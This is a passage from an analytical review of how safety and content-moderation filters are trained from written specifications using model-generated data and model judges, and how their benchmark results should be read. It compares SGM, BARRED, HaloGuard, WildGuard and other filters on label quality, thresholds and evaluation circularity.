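BARRED's unchecked labels may have contained many errors of this second kind. If the ablation's test set was balanced, as Mazza and Levi intended, an accuracy of 0.58 is not far above guessing. Random errors in a quarter of the labels wouldn't normally reduce the accuracy of a filter trained on 1,000 examples that much, but a generator that repeatedly mislabelled the same kinds of boundary case could. This is only an inference, since the rejection rate comes from the task on research plans and the ablation may use a different task.

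### Whether a panel removes shared mistakes

A panel can correct one judge's misreading if the other judges don't share it. If they do share it, they will agree on the wrong label, and neither averaging nor requiring unanimity will help.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often models share mistakes, using a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

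Kohli recorded each model's errors as a list of ones and zeros and calculated the correlation between every two lists. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

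The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

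These figures may not carry over to moderation. People disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" could be reasonable readings. But a specification also leaves room for interpretation, and generators are meant to produce boundary cases where readings differ. If SGM's three judges had the same average correlation, they would be worth about 1.7 independent judges and would still average out some random error.

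Using judges from different developers may help less than one would expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Contrary to the study's prediction, neither a shared model family nor a shared prompt style explained which judges had more errors in common. Closely related models can still be especially alike. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

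BARRED is more exposed to this problem than SGM because it uses the same model, GPT-5-mini, as both judges and as the generator whose labels they check. The lenient and strict instructions should expose examples whose labels depend on how generously one reads the rule, but they can't supply a fact that GPT-5-mini lacks. When Mazza and Levi gave GPT-5-mini the health-advice task directly, it disagreed with 27% of the human labels.

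SGM's panel isn't fully separate from its generators either, because Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 2 27B also wrote compliant answers. If Qwen classifies gelatine as acceptable, it may put gelatine in a supposedly compliant recipe and then give that recipe a 5. Command R+ is the only one of the three judges that wasn't used to generate data.

### The labels that people still supply

Judges can agree on a mistake, so a developer needs some labels from outside the panel to check them. Mu and colleagues used 518 such labels. Their graders supplied a reward for training OpenAI's main model rather than labels for a filter, but checking them poses the same problem.

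They first broke their policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user", because models were more accurate on narrow questions than on a whole policy. A program then combined the results into a ranking. For the pork rule, the questions might be whether a recipe has an ingredient that comes from pigs and whether the answer recommends eating it. A developer could then see that a judge is wrong about gelatine specifically, which a single score from 1 to 5 would hide.

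The researchers labelled every statement for each of the 518 answers by hand, then revised the graders' prompts until the verdicts matched the hand labels well. They reported average accuracy for graders of four sizes.

| Grader size | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large, comparable to GPT-4 | 93.6% |

The figures may be slightly optimistic because the team tuned the prompts on at least some of the same answers, but they still show that a developer can't assume a cheap judge will apply the rules correctly. The team used the 518 labels to calibrate graders that helped check about 27,000 generated answers. When the team improved a prompt, it could relabel everything at once, whereas correcting human labels may mean collecting them again.

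People make systematic errors too. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues still warn that replacing human feedback with a model's could magnify the model's biases, and they suggest combining both kinds of feedback.

Cheng and colleagues used human labels more directly. An existing classifier sorted their generated texts by predicted label. A program then divided each group into 20 clusters of similar texts, and a person labelled only the text at the centre of each cluster. The other texts in the cluster received the same label, so a task with two labels needs 40 human decisions, however many texts there are.

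But the figure of 40 doesn't include the labelled examples used to train the classifier that sorted the texts, about 44,000 from five academic datasets. A company with a new rule about pork or employee locations would have no such classifier.

Giving every text in a cluster the same label also turns one mistake into many. When Cheng and colleagues checked two texts from each cluster, the labels were 87.5% to 100% accurate, depending on the source dataset. Eight of the nine errors were health information labelled as health advice. A detector trained only on the generated texts also flagged too many texts, with 93% recall but 75% precision. The label errors may have contributed, although the training set was also small, at 1,140 texts.

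Which examples people review matters as much as how many they label. Reviewing only the examples on which the judges disagree misses the mistakes that all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 29 of those. A random sample would include some unanimous mistakes but could easily miss a rare kind. If gelatine appears in one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 518 answers has a 60% chance of including no mention of it.

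A developer could instead label ten examples for each line of the specification. The longer pork rule has six lines, so it would need 60 labels. Ten examples per line are too few to measure a judge's error rate accurately, but they would show if a judge passes all ten gelatine recipes. The developer could then add gelatine to the rubric and have the judges rescore the whole dataset.

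## Training the filter and checking that it follows the specification

SGM's judges scored every answer against every rule, but the filter trains on only some of those scores. In task T7, Fatehkia and colleagues balance the labels and then fit a model to predict them.

### Balancing the scores

Most answers are unrelated to any given rule. An answer about bank payments gets a 5 under a rule about pork, and so do thousands of others, so a filter could get a low average error by always predicting a score near 5. To prevent this, Fatehkia and colleagues sort each rule's examples by label into eight half-point buckets from 1.0 to 5.0 and cut every bucket to the size of the smallest. They use 80% of the examples for training, 5% for choosing settings and 15% for testing.

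The amount of data for each rule therefore depends on how many answers received its rarest score. About 24,300 of the 216,062 English answers remained for the rule on medical advice, roughly 3,000 per bucket. The three largest datasets all concern regional values, perhaps because judges give more middling scores when a rule is vague.

Balancing also gives a lot of weight to answers on which the judges disagreed. If three judges each give a whole number, the only possible average between 1.5 and 2 is 1.67, which three equal scores can't produce. The same applies to 2.67 and 3.67, the only possible labels in two other buckets. At least three eighths of the training data must therefore be answers on which the judges disagreed. Many of these are probably useful borderline cases, but others will be like the gelatine marshmallows, where the label of 3.7 was the average of a 1 and two 5s.

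### Fitting the model

The filter is a regression model, meaning that it predicts a number instead of choosing a class. Fatehkia and colleagues trained one version from RoBERTa, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that had already learned English and Arabic, and another from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In the usual design, the base model turns a question and answer x into a list of numbers h(x), and a small final layer called a head computes the score for rule j:

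ŝⱼ(x) = wⱼ · h(x) + bⱼ

A filter for one rule has one head, while a joint filter has 17 heads that share the same h(x), so it can score an answer against every rule in one pass.

The published settings for SGM give the optimiser, batch size and learning rate but no loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise. The standard choice for regression is mean squared error. For N examples with labels sᵢⱼ, it is

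L = (1/N) Σᵢ (ŝⱼ(xᵢ) − sᵢⱼ)²

and a joint filter would minimise the sum over all 17 rules.

The choice of loss can affect the filter's verdicts. Suppose five nearly identical gelatine recipes have the labels 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5. Squared error is lowest when the filter predicts the mean label, 3.8, while absolute error is lowest at the median, so a filter trained with absolute error would predict 5 despite the two low scores.

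Training takes fairly little compute. On a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the joint RoBERTa filter took 12 hours and the Gemma filter took 44. The team tried three learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss on the validation data.

### Turning a score into a decision

To act on a score, the application needs a threshold tⱼ for each rule. It flags the answer if ŝⱼ(x) < tⱼ. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to invented scores from a pork filter.

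| Answer | Score | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full English breakfast with bacon | 1.2 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Carbonara with pancetta or mushrooms | 2.8 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Marshmallows made with gelatine | 3.7 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| History of salt pork in the navy | 3.8 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| How to approve a bank payment | 4.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

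None of these three thresholds classifies all five correctly under the fuller version of the pork rule, which forbids the marshmallows and allows the history. A threshold of 3.75 would work here, but only because the two scores happen to be in the right order.

For general safety, Fatehkia and colleagues set the threshold at 3.5 for the Gemma filter and 3.9 for the RoBERTa filter. These values gave the highest F1 on the training portions of public safety benchmarks, which the team had not used to train the filters. The two filters learned from the same labels but needed different thresholds, so a developer can't copy a threshold from one filter to another. A company with a rule about pork has no public benchmark for it and would have to label some examples itself to choose a threshold.

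False positives also add up across rules. If each of 17 rules wrongly flags 1% of answers and the mistakes are independent, at least one rule will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%, of answers that break none of them. The real figure should be lower, because a dietary rule will rarely flag an answer about tax. But a threshold that works for one rule may still wrongly flag too many answers when applied to the whole set.

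### SGM's results on its own test data

The table shows the mean absolute error on SGM's test set, averaged over the 17 rules.

| Filter | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 17 separate filters | 0.40 |
| RoBERTa, one joint filter | 0.38 |
| Gemma, one joint filter | 0.36 |

The filters reproduce the panel's scores quite closely. An error of 0.36 is about as much as a label changes when one of the three judges moves its score by one point. A filter that always predicted 3 would have an error of about 1, because the test set has roughly equal numbers of answers at each level.

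The joint filter did no worse than the 17 separate ones, even though some of its rules conflict, and it needs only one model at run time. Separate filters still have an advantage when one rule changes often, because a developer can retrain only that rule's filter. Using a base model six times larger reduced the error by only 0.02. The larger model had a clearer lead on public safety benchmarks, so SGM's own test may understate how much the choice of base model matters.

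Fatehkia and colleagues trained RoBERTa filters on English, on Arabic and on both. Filters trained in one language could score answers in the other, though training on both worked better. The Arabic answers are machine translations of the English ones, so the experiment tests transfer between languages but not performance on Arabic as people actually write it.

The team also reports an AUC of 0.99 for separating violations from compliant answers, but this excludes answers with labels between 2.5 and 3.5. Those answers include many of the hardest cases and should make up about a quarter of a balanced test set.

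### Filters that write out a label

Language models can also classify text by generating a label. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses this design. Its two models choose from 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a category, such as "unsafe" and "violence". For a prompt x and a label made of tokens y₁ to y_T (tokens are the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time), training minimises the cross-entropy

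L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This is the same loss that trains an ordinary language model, applied only to the label. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each correct token. That probability also serves as a confidence score for the category. Astroware uses held-out data to set a separate threshold for each label, so the filter can catch more violations in high-risk categories and raise fewer false alarms in categories with many innocent uses. HaloGuard's labels identify for the application which kind of rule a prompt broke, though they don't grade severity as SGM's scores do.

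Mazza and Levi needed far less data. For each BARRED task, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 generated examples. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and several sizes of Qwen2.5, which they trained with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original model and trains two thin matrices added to each large matrix it adapts. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the human-made test examples from between 48% and 60%, depending on the task, to between 85% and 93%.

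The fine-tuned models get the same classification prompt as the untrained models in the comparison, so the prompt presumably still includes the one-sentence rule with each example. Training teaches the models how to apply it. Going from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters helped more on some rules than others, raising accuracy by 1 point on repetition, 5 on privacy and 6 on health advice.

In *PAM*, the revised version of SGM, Fatehkia and colleagues compared three filter designs. The first has a regression head for each rule, the second writes all the scores as a list, and the third also writes an explanation, which it learns from the judges' explanations. The version with regression heads had the lowest error on PAMBench, a set of tests labelled by people. Writing explanations made the filter slower but no more accurate.

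### What a generated test measures

All of SGM's internal results come from answers that the pipeline generated and its own judges scored. The filter was trained on labels from the same judges, so the test can't reveal a mistake they share, such as passing gelatine.

Let f be the filter's score for an answer, j the judges' label and h the score that the author of the specification would give. For any answer,

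|f − h| ≤ |f − j| + |j − h|

SGM's test measures only the average difference between the filter and the judges, |f − j|, which was 0.36 for the Gemma filter. If the judges' labels differed from the author's by 1 point on average, the filter's average error against the author could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.36 with the same test result.

The questions are a second source of circularity, because any case the generators didn't produce is missing from both the training and the test data. Having people relabel the test answers would correct the labels without adding the missing cases. Real messages would add them, but if the judges scored those messages, the labels would still contain the judges' mistakes. A developer needs real or independently written messages, labeled by people who know the purpose of the rule.

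Judge models can also make a test set look cleaner than real use by removing disputed examples. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports evidence of this from a neighbouring field, the testing of models that evaluate AI agents. Three people compared each pair of examples, and model judges then filtered the pairs. The judges tended to remove pairs the people had disagreed on, so human agreement was higher on the remaining pairs. The annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs were not obviously easier. A moderation filter can't avoid disputed cases, because users will send them.

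Testing on a public benchmark can also become circular if the developer corrects the labels using its own specification. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of the cases where HaloGuard disagreed with its English benchmarks, judged each one by HaloGuard's constitution, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. Changing those labels lowered the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of the corrections look reasonable, such as those to "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination", which the benchmarks had counted as harmful.

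The constitution is the right standard for checking HaloGuard's verdicts, but *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a review of only those that disagreed with the benchmark. If the model had flagged the joke, which the constitution allows, its verdict would have matched the benchmark's and the review would have missed the false positive. Such a review can raise the score but can hardly lower it. Reviewing a random sample of all the verdicts would have given a fairer estimate.

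### BARRED's two kinds of test

Mazza and Levi tested their filters on both human-made and generated examples, which gives some idea of how much generated tests overstate a filter's performance. The human-made privacy and repetition tests extend dialogues from a public benchmark. For the research-plan test, a person introduced faults into valid plans. The health test samples an existing labelled dataset. The generated tests were made in much the same way as the training data, but with new starting examples, dimensions and values, and a person checked every example.

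The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the number of test examples in brackets. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows the difference with a 95% margin of error.

| Task | Human-made test | Generated test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.85 (200) | 0.98 (123) | 13 ± 6 |
| Privacy | 0.85 (112) | 0.97 (117) | 12 ± 7 |
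| Research plans | 0.92 (164) | 0.98 (124) | 6 ± 5 |
| Repetition | 0.93 (158) | 0.91 (114) | −2 ± 7 |

On health advice, the filter was wrong on 15% of the human-made examples but 2% of the generated ones, so a company that tested it only on generated examples would have greatly underestimated its error rate. There was a similar gap on privacy but no sign of one on repetition, perhaps because a rule about saying the same thing three times leaves less room for interpretation than the word "advice".

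Fine-tuning on generated data doesn't fully explain the gaps, because every model in the comparison did better on the generated health test, including those never trained on BARRED's data. GPT-5-mini, which BARRED uses to write and judge examples, had the largest gap, scoring 0.73 on the human-made test and 0.94 on the generated one. The generated examples probably match how GPT-5-mini classifies health advice better than they match how the original dataset's human labellers did. Those labellers also had their own definition, so the human-made test isn't a perfect measure of what a particular company would want.

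The research plans show a different pattern. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 on the human-made test and 0.58 on the generated one, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.50 and 0.40. After fine-tuning, Qwen did better on the generated test than on the human-made one. It may have learned the kinds of fault that the pipeline puts into plans, or it may have learned real requirements that the human-made test covers less thoroughly. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

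Human review of generated examples is useful for correcting wrong labels, but it doesn't replace a human-made test, because reviewers can't tell from the examples when real users would have written something different.

### How many labels a test needs

For an accuracy p measured on n independent examples, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano had an accuracy of 87% on the 112 human-made privacy examples. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/112), or 0.032, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Its accuracy on similar examples could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 93%, so 112 examples are too few to tell whether it is better than the fine-tuned Qwen model, which scored 85%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 480 examples.

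Ten gelatine recipes are enough to detect a filter that wrongly passes all such recipes. Ten correct verdicts are less informative, because a filter that gets 26% of such recipes wrong still has a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

Missed violations are harder to count than false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 100 violations, the filter flagged 486 messages, 90 of them correctly. A person who reads 100 of the flagged messages will find about 18 violations, which gives a fair estimate of the precision. But the 9,514 messages that the filter passed contain only ten violations. A person who reads 300 of those will most likely find none, and that result is compatible with violations in up to about 1% of the passed messages, or 95 missed violations. The reader therefore can't rule out a recall as low as 49%.

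Misses should be more common among answers that the filter scored just above the threshold, so it helps to read more of those. The reviewer then has to weight the results by the number of answers in each score range. This sampling will still miss violations that the filter confidently scores as a 5, so the developer should also write some difficult cases by hand.

### A check with a small sample

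A company can check its pork filter without building a benchmark. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 200 answers from real use, or from colleagues trying out the assistant before launch. Add a few for each line of the specification.
2. Have the author of the rule and one other person label them separately, without seeing the filter's scores. If the two disagree, the rule is probably unclear.
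3. Run the filter and read every error. For each one, search the training data for similar examples and look at their labels.
4. Correct the cause, generate new data where necessary, retrain the filter and test it on a fresh sample.

The third step matters because the same wrong verdict can have several causes.

| What the training data contains | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No similar examples | The generators didn't cover the case | Name it in the specification or the generation prompts |
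| Similar examples with wrong labels, and the rule doesn't cover them | The judges had to guess | Add a line to the rule and the rubric |
| Similar examples with wrong labels, though the rule is clear | The judges misread the rule | Revise the rubric or replace a judge |
| Similar examples with correct labels | The filter hasn't learned the distinction | Add more examples, move the threshold or use a larger base model |

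The fourth step needs a fresh sample because the company has adjusted the specification to fit the first sample. The first sample can still show whether a later change brings back an old fault, but the filter's score on it is no longer a fair estimate of accuracy. The multilingual results in *HaloGuard 1.0* have this weakness. Astroware tested the models on PolyGuardPrompts at every major stage of training and used the results to adjust the training data. It presents the benchmark as a test on unfamiliar data. The prompts themselves may be unfamiliar, but the benchmark had influenced what the models learned.

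### Conversations

The sample should include whole conversations if the rule depends on earlier messages. SGM's examples are all single turns, so its test score doesn't measure how well the filter catches violations that are apparent only from earlier messages. A developer could paste the whole conversation into the filter's input, but the filter wasn't trained on text in that form, so its scores might be unreliable.

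BARRED shows that the same general approach can handle conversations if the training examples are conversations. Its repetition rule depends on whether a user has repeated a message three times, which a filter cannot tell from a single message. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 93% on human-made dialogues for this rule.

To handle long input, *HaloGuard 1.0* divides it into overlapping windows, classifies each one and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that start 2,048 tokens apart, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes. This catches a harmful request behind pages of innocent text. It can still miss a violation whose parts are too far apart to share a window, such as a lasagna recipe given many messages after the user said they keep kosher.

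## Comparison with filters trained on curated safety datasets

Public safety benchmarks provide an independent check on specification-trained filters, because other teams chose the examples and labels. They also allow a direct comparison with established filters. On four such benchmarks, SGM's better filter has an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the best established filter. It is hard to say how much of that difference comes from the training data, partly because many established filters also learned from model-written text.

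### What the curated filters learned from

Meta's first Llama Guard comes closest to the usual idea of a curated filter. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took human-written prompts from an Anthropic safety dataset and had an internal Llama model answer them, sometimes helpfully and sometimes with a refusal. Meta's red team then labelled the 13,997 prompts and their answers by hand against six categories of harm. Meta trained the filter on three quarters of the pairs. Some categories were very small, with only 89 prompts about suicide or self-harm before the split.

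*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a Google filter trained on mostly machine-written text that people labeled. Google generated 120,000 examples, mainly with its Gemini model, and added 14,000 from Anthropic's data. It then used active learning to select 15,000 varied examples, most of which an existing model had classified with low confidence. Three people rated each example, and the majority decided the label. Google used 10,500 examples for training and the rest for testing.

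Models wrote most of the training text for WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, and also supplied most of the labels. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the training set in enough detail to add up the parts.

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers generated by models | 75,380 | 86.9% |
| Prompts that annotators wrote for older datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
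| Prompts from real chatbot users | 1,888 | 2.2% |

The human-written prompts have no answers, so all 37,976 prompt-answer pairs are machine-written. GPT-4 checked the labels on the generated answers and changed those that didn't match the text. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the prompts from real users. When people labelled a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 92% of prompts and 95% of refusals, but on only 82% of judgements about whether an answer was harmful.

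WildGuard's method also looks a lot like SGM's. Rao and colleagues started from 13 categories of harm and generated harmful prompts for each, and harmless prompts that resemble them. They disguised both kinds with jailbreak tactics extracted from real conversations. They then instructed several models, including three Dolphin models, to comply or refuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* nevertheless lists WildGuard's data as collected and annotated.

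*SALAD-Bench* (2024) introduced MD-Judge, a filter trained on a mixture of question-and-answer pairs from three public datasets (BeaverTails, LMSYS-Chat and ToxicChat) and questions rewritten as attacks. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers to those attacks and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote the unsafe ones, which could let a filter partly separate the two by style.

"Curated" means that a team selected the data using a fixed list of harms, not necessarily that people wrote or labelled it. Comparing SGM with WildGuard is largely a matter of comparing two ways of generating data.

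### Mixed training in 2026

Newer filters still combine data sources. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi et al., 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA filter that checks images as well as text. Its largest source of training data is a set of images and prompts labelled by in-house annotators. The team translated the text into 12 languages and had a large Qwen model write explanations for the verdicts. They then added existing safety datasets, along with ordinary documents and charts that should reduce false positives on office work.

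Generated examples are the smallest source, and NVIDIA used them mainly for jailbreaks, refusals, and harms that are rare, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write about. NVIDIA accepted slightly lower accuracy on text so that the filter could also cover images. On three text benchmarks, the filter's average F1 was 0.85 for prompts and 0.83 for answers, compared with 0.89 and 0.86 for Qwen3Guard, a text-only filter from the developers of the Qwen models.

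*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.3-billion-parameter filter on WildGuard's training set, with extra labels from GPT-4.1 for the type of harm and the jailbreak tactic. The model classifies a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 was 87.7% on five prompt benchmarks and 82.7% on four answer benchmarks, within two points of the best filter on each.

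### SGM on four public benchmarks

Fatehkia and colleagues tested SGM on four sets of prompt-answer pairs. BeaverTails has 33,400 pairs that people labelled against 14 categories of harm, SafeRLHF has 16,422 pairs, and HarmBench has 602, some from jailbreaks. WildGuardMix consists of the 1,725 pairs that Rao and colleagues set aside for testing. The results are F1 scores.

| Filter | Parameters | BeaverTails | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix | Average |
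|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 0.84 | 0.86 | – | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SGM (Gemma) | 2B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SGM (RoBERTa) | 0.4B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | 7B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
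| ShieldGemma | 9B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

This is a good result for a small filter whose safety rules are each a single sentence. Neither SGM filter was trained on any of the benchmarks, and Fatehkia and colleagues tuned ShieldGemma's thresholds the same way as SGM's.

Fatehkia and colleagues describe SGM's average as the third-highest, but their ranking excludes GPT-4. They took GPT-4's scores from other papers and give none for SafeRLHF, where most filters score well. On the three datasets where every filter has a score, WildGuard averages 0.81, MD-Judge 0.80 and SGM 0.78. GPT-4 averages higher than all three, which puts SGM fourth, and SGM trails WildGuard by nearly four points instead of three.

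F1 alone also doesn't show which kind of error each filter makes, so a developer can't tell from this comparison whether SGM would block more innocent answers than WildGuard. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share b of harmful items, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). If half the items are harmful, that comes to 0.67, so scores of 0.70 on such a test are less impressive than they look.

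*PAM*, Fatehkia and colleagues' revised version of SGM, claims in its abstract that its filters now match the best safety filters and outperform them on PAMBench, whose labels cover age limits, diet, culture and medical guidance. Matching the best safety filters is weaker evidence for generated data than the SGM result, because PAM's safety filter was also trained on 50,000 examples from public safety datasets. The advantage on PAMBench is expected, since a filter trained to flag weapons and hate speech would not learn to flag a pork recipe.

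### HaloGuard on seven benchmarks

HaloGuard classifies prompts instead of answers, so its scores aren't comparable with SGM's, even on benchmarks with the same name. The F1 scores below are the developer's own, from *HaloGuard 1.0*. The last column averages all seven benchmarks, including the three not shown.

| Filter | Parameters | OpenAI | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuard | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
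| HaloGuard | 4B | 87.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8B | 83.7 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 74.1 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 68.8 | 91.4 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 72.1 | 89.4 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 73.5 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 80.5 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 70.0 |

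Astroware's abstract reports an F1 of 92.0 and a false positive rate of 3.5% for the larger model, compared with a false positive rate of 4.3% for the smaller one. But the paper contains two sets of error rates for the larger model. One has 3.5% false positives and 9.6% misses, and the other has 4.7% false positives and 7.7% misses. The extra size reduces false positives according to the first set and misses according to the second, and the paper makes both claims in different places.

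Two of the benchmarks missing from the table, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, are too easy to distinguish between the better filters. A filter can also score higher on them by flagging more. When Zaratiana and colleagues added rules that could only turn a "safe" verdict into an "unsafe" one, GLiGuard's F1 rose by 5.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.5 on HarmBench, but fell by 6.1 on OpenAI's set. Leaving out the two easy benchmarks increases the smaller HaloGuard model's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen from 3.9 points to 5.5.

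HaloGuard's lead is less certain on the benchmarks where it is largest, because its training data may resemble those tests. Its generator imitated prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both Aegis datasets. Astroware does not list OpenAI's set among the sources for these prompts. On that set, the smaller HaloGuard model leads the best rival by 2.7 points and the larger one leads by 6.4.

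The WildGuard score also conflicts with another of Astroware's results. PolyGuardPrompts, the multilingual benchmark, consists largely of translations of WildGuard's data. It has about 29,000 items in 17 languages, close to 17 times the 1,725 items in the WildGuard test, so its English part is probably the WildGuard test itself. The smaller HaloGuard scored 95.9 on the WildGuard test but 87.1 on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts, where its false positive rate was 22.1%. Astroware may have set a lower threshold for the multilingual test. At that threshold, HaloGuard would be slightly behind WildGuard on the WildGuard test instead of seven points ahead.

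The scores reported for competing filters aren't an independent check either. *HaloGuard 1.0* and *GLiGuard* both report scores for the same six other filters on the same five benchmarks, and all 30 pairs of scores match to the decimal. One team probably copied the other's scores, or both took them from an earlier paper.

### Filters do best on their own tests

Astroware's use of WildGuard prompts is one case of a wider problem in these comparisons, where several filters learned from data with the same origin as a test. WildGuard's training and test sets come from the same pool of generated examples, MD-Judge was trained on the BeaverTails training set, and the HarmBench classifiers learned to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts for that benchmark.

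Google's and the Allen Institute's filters show how large the effect can be. The table gives F1 scores on each team's own test of answers. The first column comes from *ShieldGemma* and the second from Fatehkia and colleagues.

| Filter | ShieldGemma's test | WildGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Each filter outperforms the other by 9 to 15 points on its own test, so the choice of a buyer who saw only one column would depend on which column it was.

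The overlap affects the comparison with SGM less than one might expect. MD-Judge beats SGM by five points on BeaverTails but by at most two on the other three sets, so without BeaverTails the two are about one point apart. The overlap does not explain WildGuard's lead over SGM, since the two tie on WildGuard's own test. More than half of that lead comes from HarmBench, which is small enough that each score has a margin of error of about three points.

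Filters have an advantage on their own tests partly because the test and the training data share a definition of harm. Inan and colleagues point out that two teams can list the same categories but define violations differently. For example, Llama Guard's guidelines count a kind and supportive reply to a suicidal user as a violation unless it provides links to health resources. SGM's rule only forbids content that "could enable or encourage harmful actions", so the same reply would probably pass. A test based on Llama Guard's guidelines would count this as a miss, even though SGM had followed its own rule.

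Definitions of harm also differ in scope. ShieldGemma's scores in Fatehkia and colleagues' table combine four types of harm: sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix also cover misinformation. Singh and colleagues note that the field has no common standard for harm categories, so any benchmark will suit some filters better than others.

### Two near-controlled comparisons

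SGM's Gemma filter also has less than half as many parameters as WildGuard, which should put it at a disadvantage. The disadvantage may be small, because ShieldGemma has the same average score at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and HaloGuard gains only about one point between 0.8 and 4 billion. But SGM is only three points behind WildGuard, so even a small effect of size could account for much of the gap.

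SGM and the smallest ShieldGemma both start from Google's Gemma 2 at 2 billion parameters, so model size can't explain why SGM averages 0.81 and ShieldGemma 0.70. But their training sets also differed in size, which weakens the evidence for specifications and model judges. ShieldGemma trained on about 5,000 answers, while SGM's safety rule alone had about 45,000 each in English and Arabic. ShieldGemma's text was also mostly machine-written, so we can learn little about generated text from the comparison. At most, it shows that a filter trained on a large set with model labels can beat one trained on a small set with human labels on other people's tests.

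WildGuard and GLiGuard allow the opposite comparison, because they share a training set but have very different designs. These F1 scores on answers come from *GLiGuard*.

| Benchmark | WildGuard, 7B | GLiGuard, 0.3B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.3 | 91.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 84.5 |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| XSTest | 94.7 | 74.3 |
| Average | 82.4 | 82.7 |

The two filters have almost equal averages, but they differ by 20 points on SafeRLHF and by 20 points in the opposite direction on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. GLiGuard's extra labels may explain some of these differences. Even so, the choice of base model and design can evidently change a single benchmark score by much more than the three points between SGM and WildGuard.

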